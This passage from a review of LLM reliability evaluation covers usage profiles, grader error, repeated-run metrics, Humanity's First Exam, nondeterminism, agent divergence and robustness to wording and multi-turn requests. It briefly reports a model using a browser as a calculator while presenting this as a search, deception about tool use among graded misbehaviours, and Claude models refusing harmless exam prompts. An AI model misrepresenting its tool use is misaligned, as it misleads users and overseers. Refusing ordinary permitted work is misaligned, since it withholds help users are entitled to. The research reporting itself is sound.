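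Results can also depend on what happened earlier in the same conversation. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 long series of test questions without clearing the conversation. They fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the conversation moves between unobserved states, each with its own success rate. On reading questions, Claude's success rates in the three states were 95%, 66% and 16%. The conversation tended to stay in the same state from one question to the next, so a user whose conversation entered the worst state would see a run of failures.

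On simulated data with persistent states, a method that assumed independence gave an uncertainty interval 2.4 percentage points wide, and the hidden Markov model gave one 16.2 points wide. This difference is weak evidence that the first method was severely overconfident, because the hidden Markov model's interval was still 14.6 points wide when the simulated results were independent. Shuffling Claude's real results, which should have removed any effect of order, also hardly changed the interval. The experiment therefore gives a reason to look for this kind of dependence but little evidence of how strong it is.

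### Graders that miss failures

The result of a test with no recorded failures depends on the grader's accuracy. If the grader catches half of the serious failures, 119 conversations without a recorded failure show that the rate of caught failures is below 2.5%, so the true rate could be almost 5%. The company would need 239 conversations without a recorded failure to support its original claim. False alarms make the assistant look worse than it is. If the grader wrongly fails 1% of good conversations, a perfect assistant has only a 30% chance of passing the 119-conversation test.

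False alarms are easier to deal with than missed failures, because an expert can review the few conversations the grader marked as failures. To estimate how many failures the grader missed, experts also have to review a sample of the conversations that passed, and the sample has to be large if failures are rare. Comparing several graders takes less work, but as Zhao notes, agreement between them can't reveal a bias they share.

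A grader may score the same conversation differently each time. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three language models repeatedly rate call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the user's state, such as emotion. Only 31 of the measures were repeatable enough to meet the study's criteria. Whether a refund date is right is less open to interpretation than whether a customer sounds frustrated, so a billing grader would probably be more consistent. Like an assistant, though, a grader can be consistently wrong.

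### The wrong mix of tasks

More testing reduces the uncertainty from a small sample, but it doesn't correct for an unrepresentative one. Suppose the assistant seriously fails in 1% of disputes in English and 6% of disputes in other languages. If 90% of the test conversations are in English, the measured failure rate will be about 1.5%, which is within the company's limit. If only half of the real disputes are in English, the actual rate will be 3.5%. Testing ten times as many conversations in the same proportions would make the company more confident in an estimate that is too low.

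Even a correct average failure rate over all customers can hide the difference between a customer the assistant fails 1% of the time and one it fails 6% of the time. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues describe a similar problem with self-driving cars, where fleet averages obscured safety-critical differences between vehicles. They suggest that profiles for individual users could give each person a more relevant estimate.

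### Different wordings of one task

"Dispute a duplicate charge" may be one entry in the operational profile, but customers will express it in thousands of ways. If an assistant's success depends on the wording, f(x) is itself an average. Zhao writes K(w|x) for how often a group of users words task x in the form w. The failure probability then becomes

Σ P(x) Σ K(w|x) · f(x, w),

where the inner sum runs over the wordings of each task.

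Suppose the assistant fails 1% of the time when customers write full sentences and 10% of the time when they write terse fragments. A group that writes fragments 10% of the time has a failure rate of 1.9%, while a group that writes them 70% of the time has a failure rate of 7.3%, even if both groups have the same disputes. A tester who writes one prompt in full sentences for each task would get 1% for both groups.

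Experiments with prompt formats have found large differences in f between equivalent wordings, but they don't measure K, because the researchers choose the formats. Zhao suggests estimating K from the edits people make to their own requests and from the different ways they naturally express the same need. A variation also has to leave the task unchanged. A program that measures textual similarity may rate "I was charged twice" and "I was charged twice again" as nearly identical, but the second customer has a different problem.

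A company that tests on a random sample of real messages, copied word for word, doesn't need to estimate K separately. The sample already contains users' wordings in their natural proportions, so adding an allowance for them would count the same risk twice.

### Profiles from real usage

Zhao presents this as a six-part research programme in which researchers would specify the claim, learn the operational profile, calibrate the grader, model the variation within tasks, model the dependence between results, and combine everything into a bound with rules for reassessment. Statisticians and software engineers have methods for many of these problems, but nobody has validated the whole framework on an assistant in service. Zhao also says that the available data may fit several estimates, so the right conclusion may be that the evidence doesn't support the claim. The framework doesn't cover attackers,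 who choose inputs to cause failures, and it would need further work for agents.

The operational profile may be the hardest part to get, because the companies that run assistants keep most records of their use private. HIP-LLM used the sizes of its test sets as a stand-in. Tunctürk and colleagues give a formula for estimating a profile from a usage log. If m of M logged requests are of some kind, the estimated share lies between m/(M+s) and (m+s)/(M+s), where s is a small number that represents how much weight to give to prior assumptions. With s = 2, two billing requests out of ten give a range of 17% to 33%, and 200 out of 1,000 give 20.0% to 20.2%. (The range covers only the effect of the assumptions, and a small log is also subject to chance.)

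They had no log to try it on, however, so they assumed a split of 20% to 80%. They had also sorted the chemicals by the number of hazard warnings in the correct answer, which a company wouldn't know when a request came in. A usable profile needs categories that someone can recognise from the request.

*Beyond Capability Benchmarks* (2026) uses 26 months of records from more than 33,000 support cases about cloud services running seven families of language models. It builds a profile of each model from details such as the type of fault, its priority and the response time, without reading the text of the cases. This protects customers' privacy, but the profiles cover only reported problems. Estimating a failure rate also requires knowing how many requests succeeded and how many failures went unreported.

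The closest thing to a full test is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a message from the user, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. A grader then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same grader on real traffic to check the predictions. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Because the sample already contained tasks and wordings in roughly the right proportions, the researchers didn't need to list either.

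The predicted and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale). The study also compared the random sample with a set of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had collected because they had caused misbehaviour before. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. This is good evidence for Zhao's view that tests designed to provoke failures are a poor way to estimate how often failures happen.

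For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better mainly where rates changed substantially, which is where a forecast is most useful. Its worst error was for replies in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. It forecast 1.7 such cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

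Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test set-up and the real service, not from changes in what people asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Usage does shift, though, and rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single release than between one release and the next. Williams and colleagues suggest that using only the most recent conversations might have improved the forecasts.

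The study still falls short of the claim that Zhao wants companies to make. It estimated rates for ChatGPT users as a whole, leaving out business customers and conversations with attached files, and it measured misbehaviour rather than ordinary wrong answers. The same grader produced both the forecasts and the figures used to check them, so comparing the two would not have revealed a kind of failure that the grader always missed.

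Outside researchers can't sample private conversations, so the team repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, and the method picked the better-behaved of two models 64% of the time. That is better than guessing, but the estimates are too imprecise to support a claim like "below 2.5%".

The company in the billing example is better placed because it has records of its own customers' disputes, but some groups of customers are small. Suppose one group raises ten disputes a month and the provider changes the model every three months, so that each version handles about 30 of the group's disputes. Even if the assistant fails in none of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5%. The company could run older disputes through the new version, but OpenAI's method tests only the next reply,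 and a dispute usually takes several. It could also use evidence from its other customers, much as HIP-LLM does between related kinds of task. The bound would be tighter, but it would depend on assuming that the assistant serves the small group about as well as everyone else, which is what the company was trying to find out.

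## Tests that ask the same question many times

Evaluators can measure an assistant's consistency without access to its users by giving it the same task several times and counting the successes. They don't need an operational profile, but without one the result holds only for the tasks they chose.

The first section's estimate of pass^k is the share of all sets of k runs that contain no failure. For c successes in n runs, this is C(c,k)/C(n,k), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. Six runs contain 15 sets of four, so the estimate of pass^4 is 5/15 (33%) with one failure, 1/15 (7%) with two, and zero with three or more.

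The estimate is right on average but very rough for any one task. Milletarì and Kundu derive its exact variance. If the assistant has a 90% chance of solving a task, the true pass^4 is 65.6%, but an evaluator who does six runs will get an estimate of 100% about 53% of the time, 33% about 35% of the time, and 7% or less otherwise. The standard deviation is 37.5 percentage points, and none of the possible results is close to the true value. Even a perfect record is weak evidence, because six successes in six runs are compatible with a failure rate as high as 39%, by the same calculation that gave the billing company its 119 conversations.

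### Repeated runs are not extra tasks

Averaging over many tasks removes most of this noise, but the error bar on the average is easy to get wrong. For the average success rate on M tasks with N runs each, Milletarì and Kundu split the variance into two parts:

V/M + W/(M·N)

V measures how much the chance of success varies across tasks. W measures how much results vary by chance between runs of the same task, and is the average of ρ(1−ρ) over the tasks. Adding runs per task shrinks only the W term, while adding tasks shrinks both terms.

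They illustrate this with a simulated benchmark of 20 tasks, each run 20 times, where each task's chance of success could be anything from 0 to 100%. The average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given a standard error of 2.5 points, about a third of the right figure. More runs of the same tasks would not have helped much, because 20 tasks drawn this way leave an error of about 6.5 points even if the evaluator knows each task's success rate perfectly. Spreading the same 400 runs over 100 tasks would have cut the error to about 3.5 points.

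These figures assume that the evaluator wants to know about a wider population of tasks. If the assistant will only do those 20 tasks, the differences between them no longer count as uncertainty, and the standard error is 2.0 points.

With 400 runs, evaluators can estimate an assistant's average success rate most precisely by running 400 different tasks once each. But measuring consistency requires repeating tasks, and estimating pass^4 takes at least four runs of each. Evaluators with a fixed number of runs therefore have to accept a less precise average to measure consistency.

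Repeated runs can reveal changes that a single score would misrepresent. Milletarì and Kundu compared an open model, Qwen-3.8-27b, before and after further training that rewarded successful attempts at business tasks. Its success rate on single runs rose by 4 to 15 points in five areas of business. Its repeated-run scores also improved, but the share of tasks it solved at least once in 20 tries hardly changed. The training mostly made the model more dependable at tasks it could already do. It also made the model worse at some tasks. In banking support, the observed success rate rose on 69 tasks and fell on 28.

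### τ-bench and worst-of-k

In τ-bench, the 2024 benchmark that introduced pass^k, Yao and colleagues had one language model play a customer with a fixed set of requests, such as returning a water bottle and exchanging an office chair. The agent had to talk to this customer, follow the company's written policy and change records in a database. The designers wrote each task so that only one final state of the database was correct, and a program checked whether the agent had reached it. The benchmark had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks.

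GPT-4o, then one of the best models, succeeded in about 61% of single runs on the retail tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 in retail, the chance of succeeding in all eight runs of a task, was only about 25%, so the single-run score was a poor guide to what a shop's customers would experience over time. The failures were also concentrated in some tasks, since a 61% chance on every task would have given a pass^8 of 2%. GPT-4o must have succeeded almost every time on some tasks and far less often on others.

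Pass^k requires each answer to be marked right or wrong. When answers can earn partial marks, such as advice that covers some of the points it should, evaluators can use the lowest mark among k answers. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), which grades health conversations against criteria written by doctors, reports results this way. Suppose four answers to the same question get 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.3. The average mark is 0.7. The lower mark in each pair averages 0.55 across all six pairs, and the lowest of the four is 0.3. When the only possible marks are 0 and 1, this measure is the same as pass^k.

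Taking the minimum mark also picks out the grader's harshest mistakes. If a model marks 16 equally good answers with some random error, the lowest mark will be well below their true mark.

### Humanity's First Exam

The largest test of this kind on easy questions is Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google released in November 2026. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. Each family has an original question and three variants that change the names, the order or the picture but not the task. One prompt shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

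The researchers gave every prompt six times to each of 18 models, without tools. Their main score is the chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, or 16 out of 16. They estimate it by calculating C(c,4)/15 for each prompt, where c is the number of correct answers out of six, and multiplying the four results. One wrong answer among the 24 in a family therefore cuts the family's score to 33%, and two wrong answers on different prompts cut it to 11%.

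The table shows five of the models at the highest reasoning effort tested. The last column shows what the 16-answer score would be if every answer had the same independent chance of being wrong.

| Model | Single answer | Same prompt, 4 of 4 | Whole family, 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 49% |
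| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

All the models do much better than they would if their errors were independent, so the errors must cluster, and they do so more on individual prompts than on families. Raising GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.5% for a single prompt to the fourth power gives 90.4%, close to its actual 92.4%. For Claude Opus 5.5, the same calculation gives 59.4%, and the actual figure is 63.0%. A model that gets one prompt wrong is therefore only slightly more likely than usual to fail a near-copy of it. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of families with any mistake had mistakes on only one of the four prompts. A user who sees an assistant miscount the mugs in one photograph learns little about which other photographs it will miscount.

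Different models often fail the same prompt. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers. Asking a second model, even one from another company, therefore catches fewer errors than it would if the models' errors were unrelated.

The strict score makes the differences between models look much larger. Claude Opus 5.5 is 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers and 29.4 points behind on whole families. Some widening is inevitable when a model needs 16 right answers to score. Ranking all 18 models by single answers gives almost the same order as ranking them by whole families, with only two pairs of neighbours swapping places. The 95% intervals are also wide because there are only 136 families. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs from about 88% to 97% and overlaps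 that of second-placed GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Inability and inconsistency in one score

A model can fail a family of prompts because it never solves one of them or because it solves one only some of the time. Kelly and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, each cause accounts for roughly half of the shortfall.

The mix is very different for the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, which solves 97.9% of the prompts at least once in four tries and 97.5% all four times, a gap of 0.4 points. Those figures imply that it got about 11 prompts wrong all six times and perhaps three wrong only sometimes. The 11 are enough to explain almost all of the families it lost. On this exam, GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore almost exactly like assistant A from the first section, which always solves the same tasks and always fails the rest. Claude Opus 5.5 is considerably less consistent, with a gap of 6.4 points on single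 prompts.

The exam's "Family Reliability Gap" combines inconsistency with consistent failure on some prompts. It subtracts the 16-answer score from the chance that at least one of the 16 answers is right. A model that always solved three prompts in a family and never solved the fourth would have a gap of 100 points, even though its result on each prompt never changed. The gap on single prompts is a better measure of inconsistency. Rabanser and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring consistency separately from accuracy.

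The researchers also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. At its lowest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra solved the same 97.9% of prompts at least once in four tries, but got only 90.7% right all four times. Its score on whole families was 74.3%. More reasoning almost eliminated its inconsistency but had no measurable effect on the prompts it couldn't solve. The extra reasoning was modest, rising from an average of 14 tokens (fragments of text) to 204. Two people using GPT-6.2 Astra at different settings can therefore get quite different reliability.

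Other models responded differently to more reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 35.3% to 67.6% on whole families, while Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen did not improve. The gains were mainly on text. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 55.1% to 97.5% on arithmetic and rule-following, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

### What the models get wrong

Images appear in 58% of the prompts, and misreading them caused about 73% of the wrong answers. The most common mistakes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Many were near misses, such as a count that was off by one. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a familiar version of the question and ignored a changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with a different key condition. The top nine models scored between 83% and 97% on text-only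 families and between 64% and 89% on those with images, so the overall scores understate how well these models work for a user who sends only text.

Refusals make up 3% of the failures, and all of them came from Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs. Its score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if its refusals, and a few answers that hit a length limit, were counted as correct. Kelly and colleagues treat a refusal as a failure because nothing in the exam is harmful, which seems fair. In the break-even model, though, a refusal harms the user much less than a wrong answer, because the user can see that something went wrong.

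Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the prompts they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. This could make their errors easier to catch, or it could mean that they hedge about everything. The researchers can't tell which, because they didn't check how often the models hedged when they were right.

### How people did on the same questions

Four people answered each family's original question, using only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad. They got 90.8% right, typically in about a minute. The top 12 models all scored higher than that on single answers.

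The comparison with people is imprecise because the human average may be too high or too low. The researchers kept a question only if at least three of the four people had solved it, which raises the average, and a new group would probably do a little worse. People scored 80.3% on all 315 candidate questions. Nobody asked the same person the same question six times or tested people on the variants, so no human figure is comparable to 92.4%. Most human errors were slips, such as leaving out a letter when listing the capitals in a sentence, and people allowed tools or a second look would presumably fix many of them.

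People and models also do badly on different kinds of questions. People did best on vision (84% of the candidate questions) and worst on arithmetic and rule-following (76%), while the models scored 83% and 98% on the final questions in those categories. The gaps were almost unchanged when the researchers kept only the 86 families whose original question all four people had solved, so the models' failures don't seem to come from questions that people found tricky.

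### What a score of 92.4% doesn't mean

The exam is designed to find faults. An original question was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and each variant had to meet the same standard with seven models. The authors also wanted the failures to be shocking. Models must get ordinary easy questions wrong considerably less often than these, so a model's score is no guide to its error rate on ordinary ones.

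The choice of panel may also affect comparisons between companies. The first five models included two from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The panel for the variants had three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the exam will contain more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's, which took the top two places. The effect may be small, because one weak model was enough to get a question in, and the panel included the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which gets about a third of the final prompts wrong. Sixteen of the 18 models also came out after the questions were finished. Still, it is safer to compare models from the same company than models from different companies.

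The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, fell short on 7.6% of question families. Each family has four questions, each asked four times, and a model must get all 16 answers right. Some press reports misread the 7.6% as a failure rate for individual questions or answers. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, wrote that even the best model fails roughly one in thirteen easy questions on repeated tries. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, wrote that the best model "fails nearly 8% of the time". GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% of its answers wrong, or about one in 45. When asked a single question four times, it fell short 2.5% of the time, or about one in 40. Both rates are for questions chosen because earlier models had failed them.

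### Why identical requests get different answers

Replies to the same question vary mainly because the model draws each fragment of a reply at random, and every later fragment depends on the ones before it. If the model gives a wrong digit early in a calculation a 3% chance, about three runs in a hundred will continue from that digit.

Replies can still differ at temperature zero, when the model always picks the most likely fragment, because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, a machine that kept only three digits would get 100 if it added 0.4 to 100 and then added another 0.4, because it would round down each time. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 100.8 and round to 101. Real machines keep more digits, but the order still affects the last few. When two candidate fragments are almost tied, that difference can change which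 one ranks first.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by Horace He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines, explains where the changes in order come from. A server processes several people's requests together, and the size of the batch affects how it groups the additions. Someone's answer can therefore change depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. At temperature zero, He and colleagues asked an open model the same question 1,000 times and got 80 different replies. After they rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 replies were identical.

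Small numerical differences have more chances to change a model's decisions when it reasons for longer. *LEAP* (2026) tested a shortcut for speeding up agents, in which a smaller model guesses the next action while the main model is still working it out. The main model makes the final decision, so in principle the shortcut should change nothing. Without it, repeated runs made exactly the same decisions. On planning tasks, where each step took a second or two, between 83% and 96% of runs with the shortcut were identical to those without it. On tool-using tasks, where the model reasoned for 10 to 12 seconds per step, at least one decision changed on most tasks. These changes had no clear effect on the success rate, which rose in eight of 16 comparisons, fell in five and stayed the same in three.

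Identical replies are useful for debugging and auditing, but they don't make an assistant right more often. If an assistant solves a task 70% of the time, removing the randomness means it will either always or never solve it for that exact input. A small change to the input, such as an added comma, may then reverse the result.

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, tested how much determinism helps agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. In ten runs of each desktop task, an agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once and about 36% every time. The researchers then ran three open models at temperature zero with calculations that didn't depend on batch size. Two of the models became more reliable and one became less so. For all three, the share of tasks solved in three out of three runs was still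 8 to 13 percentage points below the single-run success rate. Since the models no longer varied, the remaining differences between runs presumably came from the computer, where a window may open a moment later or a screenshot may show a half-loaded page.

Unclear instructions were another cause. The researchers rewrote the tasks to state what the grader would look for, and the share that the GPT-5 agent solved three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 it rose from 61% to 67%. An agent that reads a vague request differently each time will satisfy a fixed grader only on some occasions, even if every reading was reasonable. Part of what repeated-run tests record as unreliability is therefore the fault of the request. (The rewritten instructions drew on the grading program, so they may also have made the tasks a little easier.)

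### Where agents' runs diverge

On one expense claim in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a set of office tasks, a Qwen model scored 0.80 out of 1 in one run and 0.10 in another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70, and Doubao scored 0.10 every time.

Benchmark averages hide these swings almost completely. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, repeated its whole evaluation three times for two models, and the standard deviation of the average score was about one point. When the grader marked the same recorded runs three times, the standard deviation was nearly the same. Some of the apparent variation in an agent may therefore come from the grader.

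The variation can also be concentrated in a few tasks. *ContractBench* (2026) ran agents at temperature zero against a simulated clock, and eight of its 33 tasks caused most of the disagreement between runs. On the other 25, three runs nearly always gave the same result. The unstable tasks tended to require the agent to decide when to act.

Mixed results are more common with harder tasks and ordinary settings. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using tools such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three complete runs, 12.5% succeeded every time, 65% failed every time and 22.5% had mixed results. That works out to a single-run success rate of about 24%. When a model solved a task at least once, it solved it all three times in only 36% of cases.

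To investigate what goes wrong, Lee compared successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task. For each task, he identified the tools used in more than half of the successful runs by other companies' models. Failed runs strayed further from this set than successful ones. The difference was undetectable in the first half of a run and became clear only towards the end. After an unusual tool call, the next call was about 23 percentage points more likely to be unusual.

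Lee concludes that straying causes failure, and estimates that restarting the third of runs that had strayed furthest by the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate by 8.8 points. The causal claim is weaker than the rest, because the random draws determine everything about a run and so can't isolate the effect of the tool calls. An agent may try one odd tool after another because it has already misread a file, which would also explain why the difference appears late. A restart could still help in that case, but only on tasks with enough successful runs to show what the usual tools are.

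*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports that 60% of runs first diverged in the first two steps, which seems to contradict this. Yagubyan ran six older models ten times each on 19 tasks, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. But his tasks needed only about two or three tool calls on average, so the first two steps made up most of the work, while Lee's tasks took around 20 turns. Yagubyan also counted any difference between two runs, whereas Lee looked for differences that distinguished success from failure.

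Yagubyan found that agents usually called the same tools in the same order but varied the details they passed to them, such as the wording of a search. Their final messages were word-for-word identical less than 5% of the time. Variation in the details had no detectable relationship with success, but agents got 90% of runs right where the choice and order of tools were stable and only 61% where they weren't. Someone checking an agent for consistency should therefore compare which tools it called, and in what order, rather than the wording of its final message.

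### Faulty questions that hide unreliable answers

When an answer key is wrong, a repeated-run test counts the assistant's correct answers as a consistent failure. If 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have wrong keys, a perfect assistant scores 95%, and one that gets 1% of the sound questions wrong scores about 94%. Developers who know the benchmark is noisy may reasonably attribute the whole shortfall to bad questions, declare the benchmark solved and move on to a harder one. They would then miss the 1% failure rate, which would matter a great deal to someone who relied on the assistant for simple work.

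In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues reviewed samples from 15 popular benchmarks and removed questions that were mislabelled or ambiguous. The leading models of the time still made mistakes on the cleaned-up versions, even on tasks as simple as primary-school word problems, so faulty questions did not explain all of their errors.

Cleaning a benchmark well enough for this purpose takes a lot of work. After Kelly and colleagues removed the questions that people found hard, they still discarded 115 of the remaining 251 families in Humanity's First Exam, for reasons such as ambiguous pictures, wrong answers and variants that had changed the task. Another model then reviewed the failures on the final version and flagged about 3% of the wrong answers as possibly correct. Even this low rate could affect the top scores because the scoring is strict.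 A single faulty prompt would lower an otherwise perfect model's score by 0.7 points, and about a dozen prompts account for GPT-6.2 Astra's entire shortfall.

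## Tests that change the wording, the conversation or the tools

Asking the same question many times measures consistency, but users seldom send exactly the same words. To measure robustness, evaluators keep the task and its correct answer fixed, change something that shouldn't matter, and see how far the success rate falls. They might add typing errors, spread a request over several messages or make a tool time out. (The question families that Kelly and colleagues wrote for Humanity's First Exam follow the same logic.)

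### Variants that leave the task alone

These tests work only if the change leaves the correct answer the same. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of a benchmark right however the questions are worded, but someone paraphrasing them accidentally changes the correct answer to 5% of them. Evaluators who keep the old answer key will mark the assistant's correct answers to those questions wrong and measure 85.5%. The assistant will look sensitive to wording, though its actual accuracy is still 90%.

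In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) accept a change to a question only if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. They apply each type of change to existing benchmarks and have a language model check 100 examples for each combination of benchmark and type of change. Three experts also check 35 examples per combination for the riskiest changes: typing errors, deleted small words, and merged or split words. In 99.8% of the judged cases, the changed question kept all the crucial information.

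Random variation between runs can also look like sensitivity to wording. An assistant that solves a task in 70% of runs may fail the reworded version by chance, so evaluators should run the original several times too. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once and treat their estimate of wording's effect as an upper limit.

Like Milletarì and Kundu, they separate the variance between questions from the variance within each question, which here comes from changing the wording instead of repeating the run. Wording accounted for up to half of the total variance. A high share doesn't necessarily mean many mistakes, because the share would be close to 100% for a model that made very few, scattered randomly over the wordings, and zero for a model that always failed the same half of the questions.

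### Formatting and typing errors

In the best-known result in this field, Sclar and colleagues (2024) varied only the spacing, separators and capital letters in prompts, and the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model, changed by up to 76 points. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) and many other papers cite this figure, which is the gap between the best and worst formats in the most extreme case, not a typical loss. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a comparable gap for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9% with its worst prompt and about 55% with its best.

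Later models are less sensitive to formatting. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) cites a comparison in which formatting still affected GPT-4, but less than it affected GPT-3.5. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity falls as models in the same family get larger, and that one worked example in the prompt reduces it substantially.

The best recent evidence comes from Romanou and colleagues. The table shows how many points four of the models they tested lost under the most harmful change of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

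| Model | Typing errors and other changes to words | Stray characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that frontier models are sensitive in much the same way as smaller ones. Their figures support this for typing errors but not for stray characters, which lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than two points. The losses are still large enough to affect close comparisons, since a single kind of change altered the models' relative ranking in 63% of cases. The test was harder for the models than ordinary use, because they had to reply with only the letter of an answer, and GPT-5 did very little reasoning first.

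More reasoning doesn't necessarily help models handle typing errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, mistyped one character in a tenth of the words across four benchmarks. When they replaced letters with neighbouring ones on the keyboard, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. Fillers such as "um" and "you know" made almost no difference to the smaller models they tested. Models have seen these fillers many times, but a typing error breaks a familiar word into unusual fragments.

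Some of this loss may come from the test rather than the models. Swapping the digits of 15 gives 51, which changes the answer to a maths problem, and a person reading the altered question couldn't recover the original number either. Zhu and colleagues report that damaged numbers were the main source of failures on their maths benchmark.

### One request spread over several messages

People often leave details out of a request and supply them later. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests how this affects the answer. In one task, the assistant must work out how long a boy needs to have 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. The paper splits the problem into five messages: the question, the reason he wants snowballs, his rate, the target and, finally, the melting. The right answer is five hours, but an assistant that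 answers before the last message will probably say three.

A language model made the split versions by dividing each instruction into pieces and rewording them as things a user might write. The researchers checked that the pieces together preserved the original information and reviewed every set by hand. During the test, another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. The assistant got credit for its best answer at any point, so it had more chances to succeed than if the user had asked only once.

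The researchers compared the split conversation with the original instruction and with a single message that listed all the reworded pieces. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores with the list averaged 95% of the original scores, so the rewording had little effect. Scores in the split conversations averaged only 61% of the original scores.

The researchers ran each task ten times in each condition to see whether the models had become less able or less dependable. They defined a model's aptitude as the 90th percentile of its ten scores, and its unreliability as the difference between the 90th and 10th percentiles. For GPT-4.1, the 90th percentile fell from 82 to 71 and the 10th from 68 to 24, so its unreliability rose from 14 points to 47. Across all the models, aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%.

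Laban and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from unreliability. Their measures overstate this, however, because four of the six kinds of task are scored only as right or wrong. A model that solves such a task in eight runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100, and so does a model that solves it in two. The success rate can therefore fall a long way without any change in aptitude. Models still solved many of the tasks in some runs, so a fresh attempt has a reasonable chance of working.

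The conversations suggest several causes. Models tended to give a complete answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer after new information arrived. Longer replies contained more assumptions, which may explain why the two reasoning models did no better than the others.

In a smaller experiment with 31 complicated instructions, using two messages instead of one widened the gap between GPT-4o's good and bad runs from 19 points to 49. With eight messages, the gap was 71 points.

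### Newer models in the same test

Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 with models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss fell from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10% to 20% on Python programming, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on the six kinds of task. In split conversations, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much older GPT-4o lost 19.3. GPT-4o had lost about 28 points in the original study, so the details of the set-up made more difference than the change from GPT-4o to Luna. Li and colleagues, for example, graded only the final answer and used temperature zero. Comparisons between models are therefore safer within one study than across studies.

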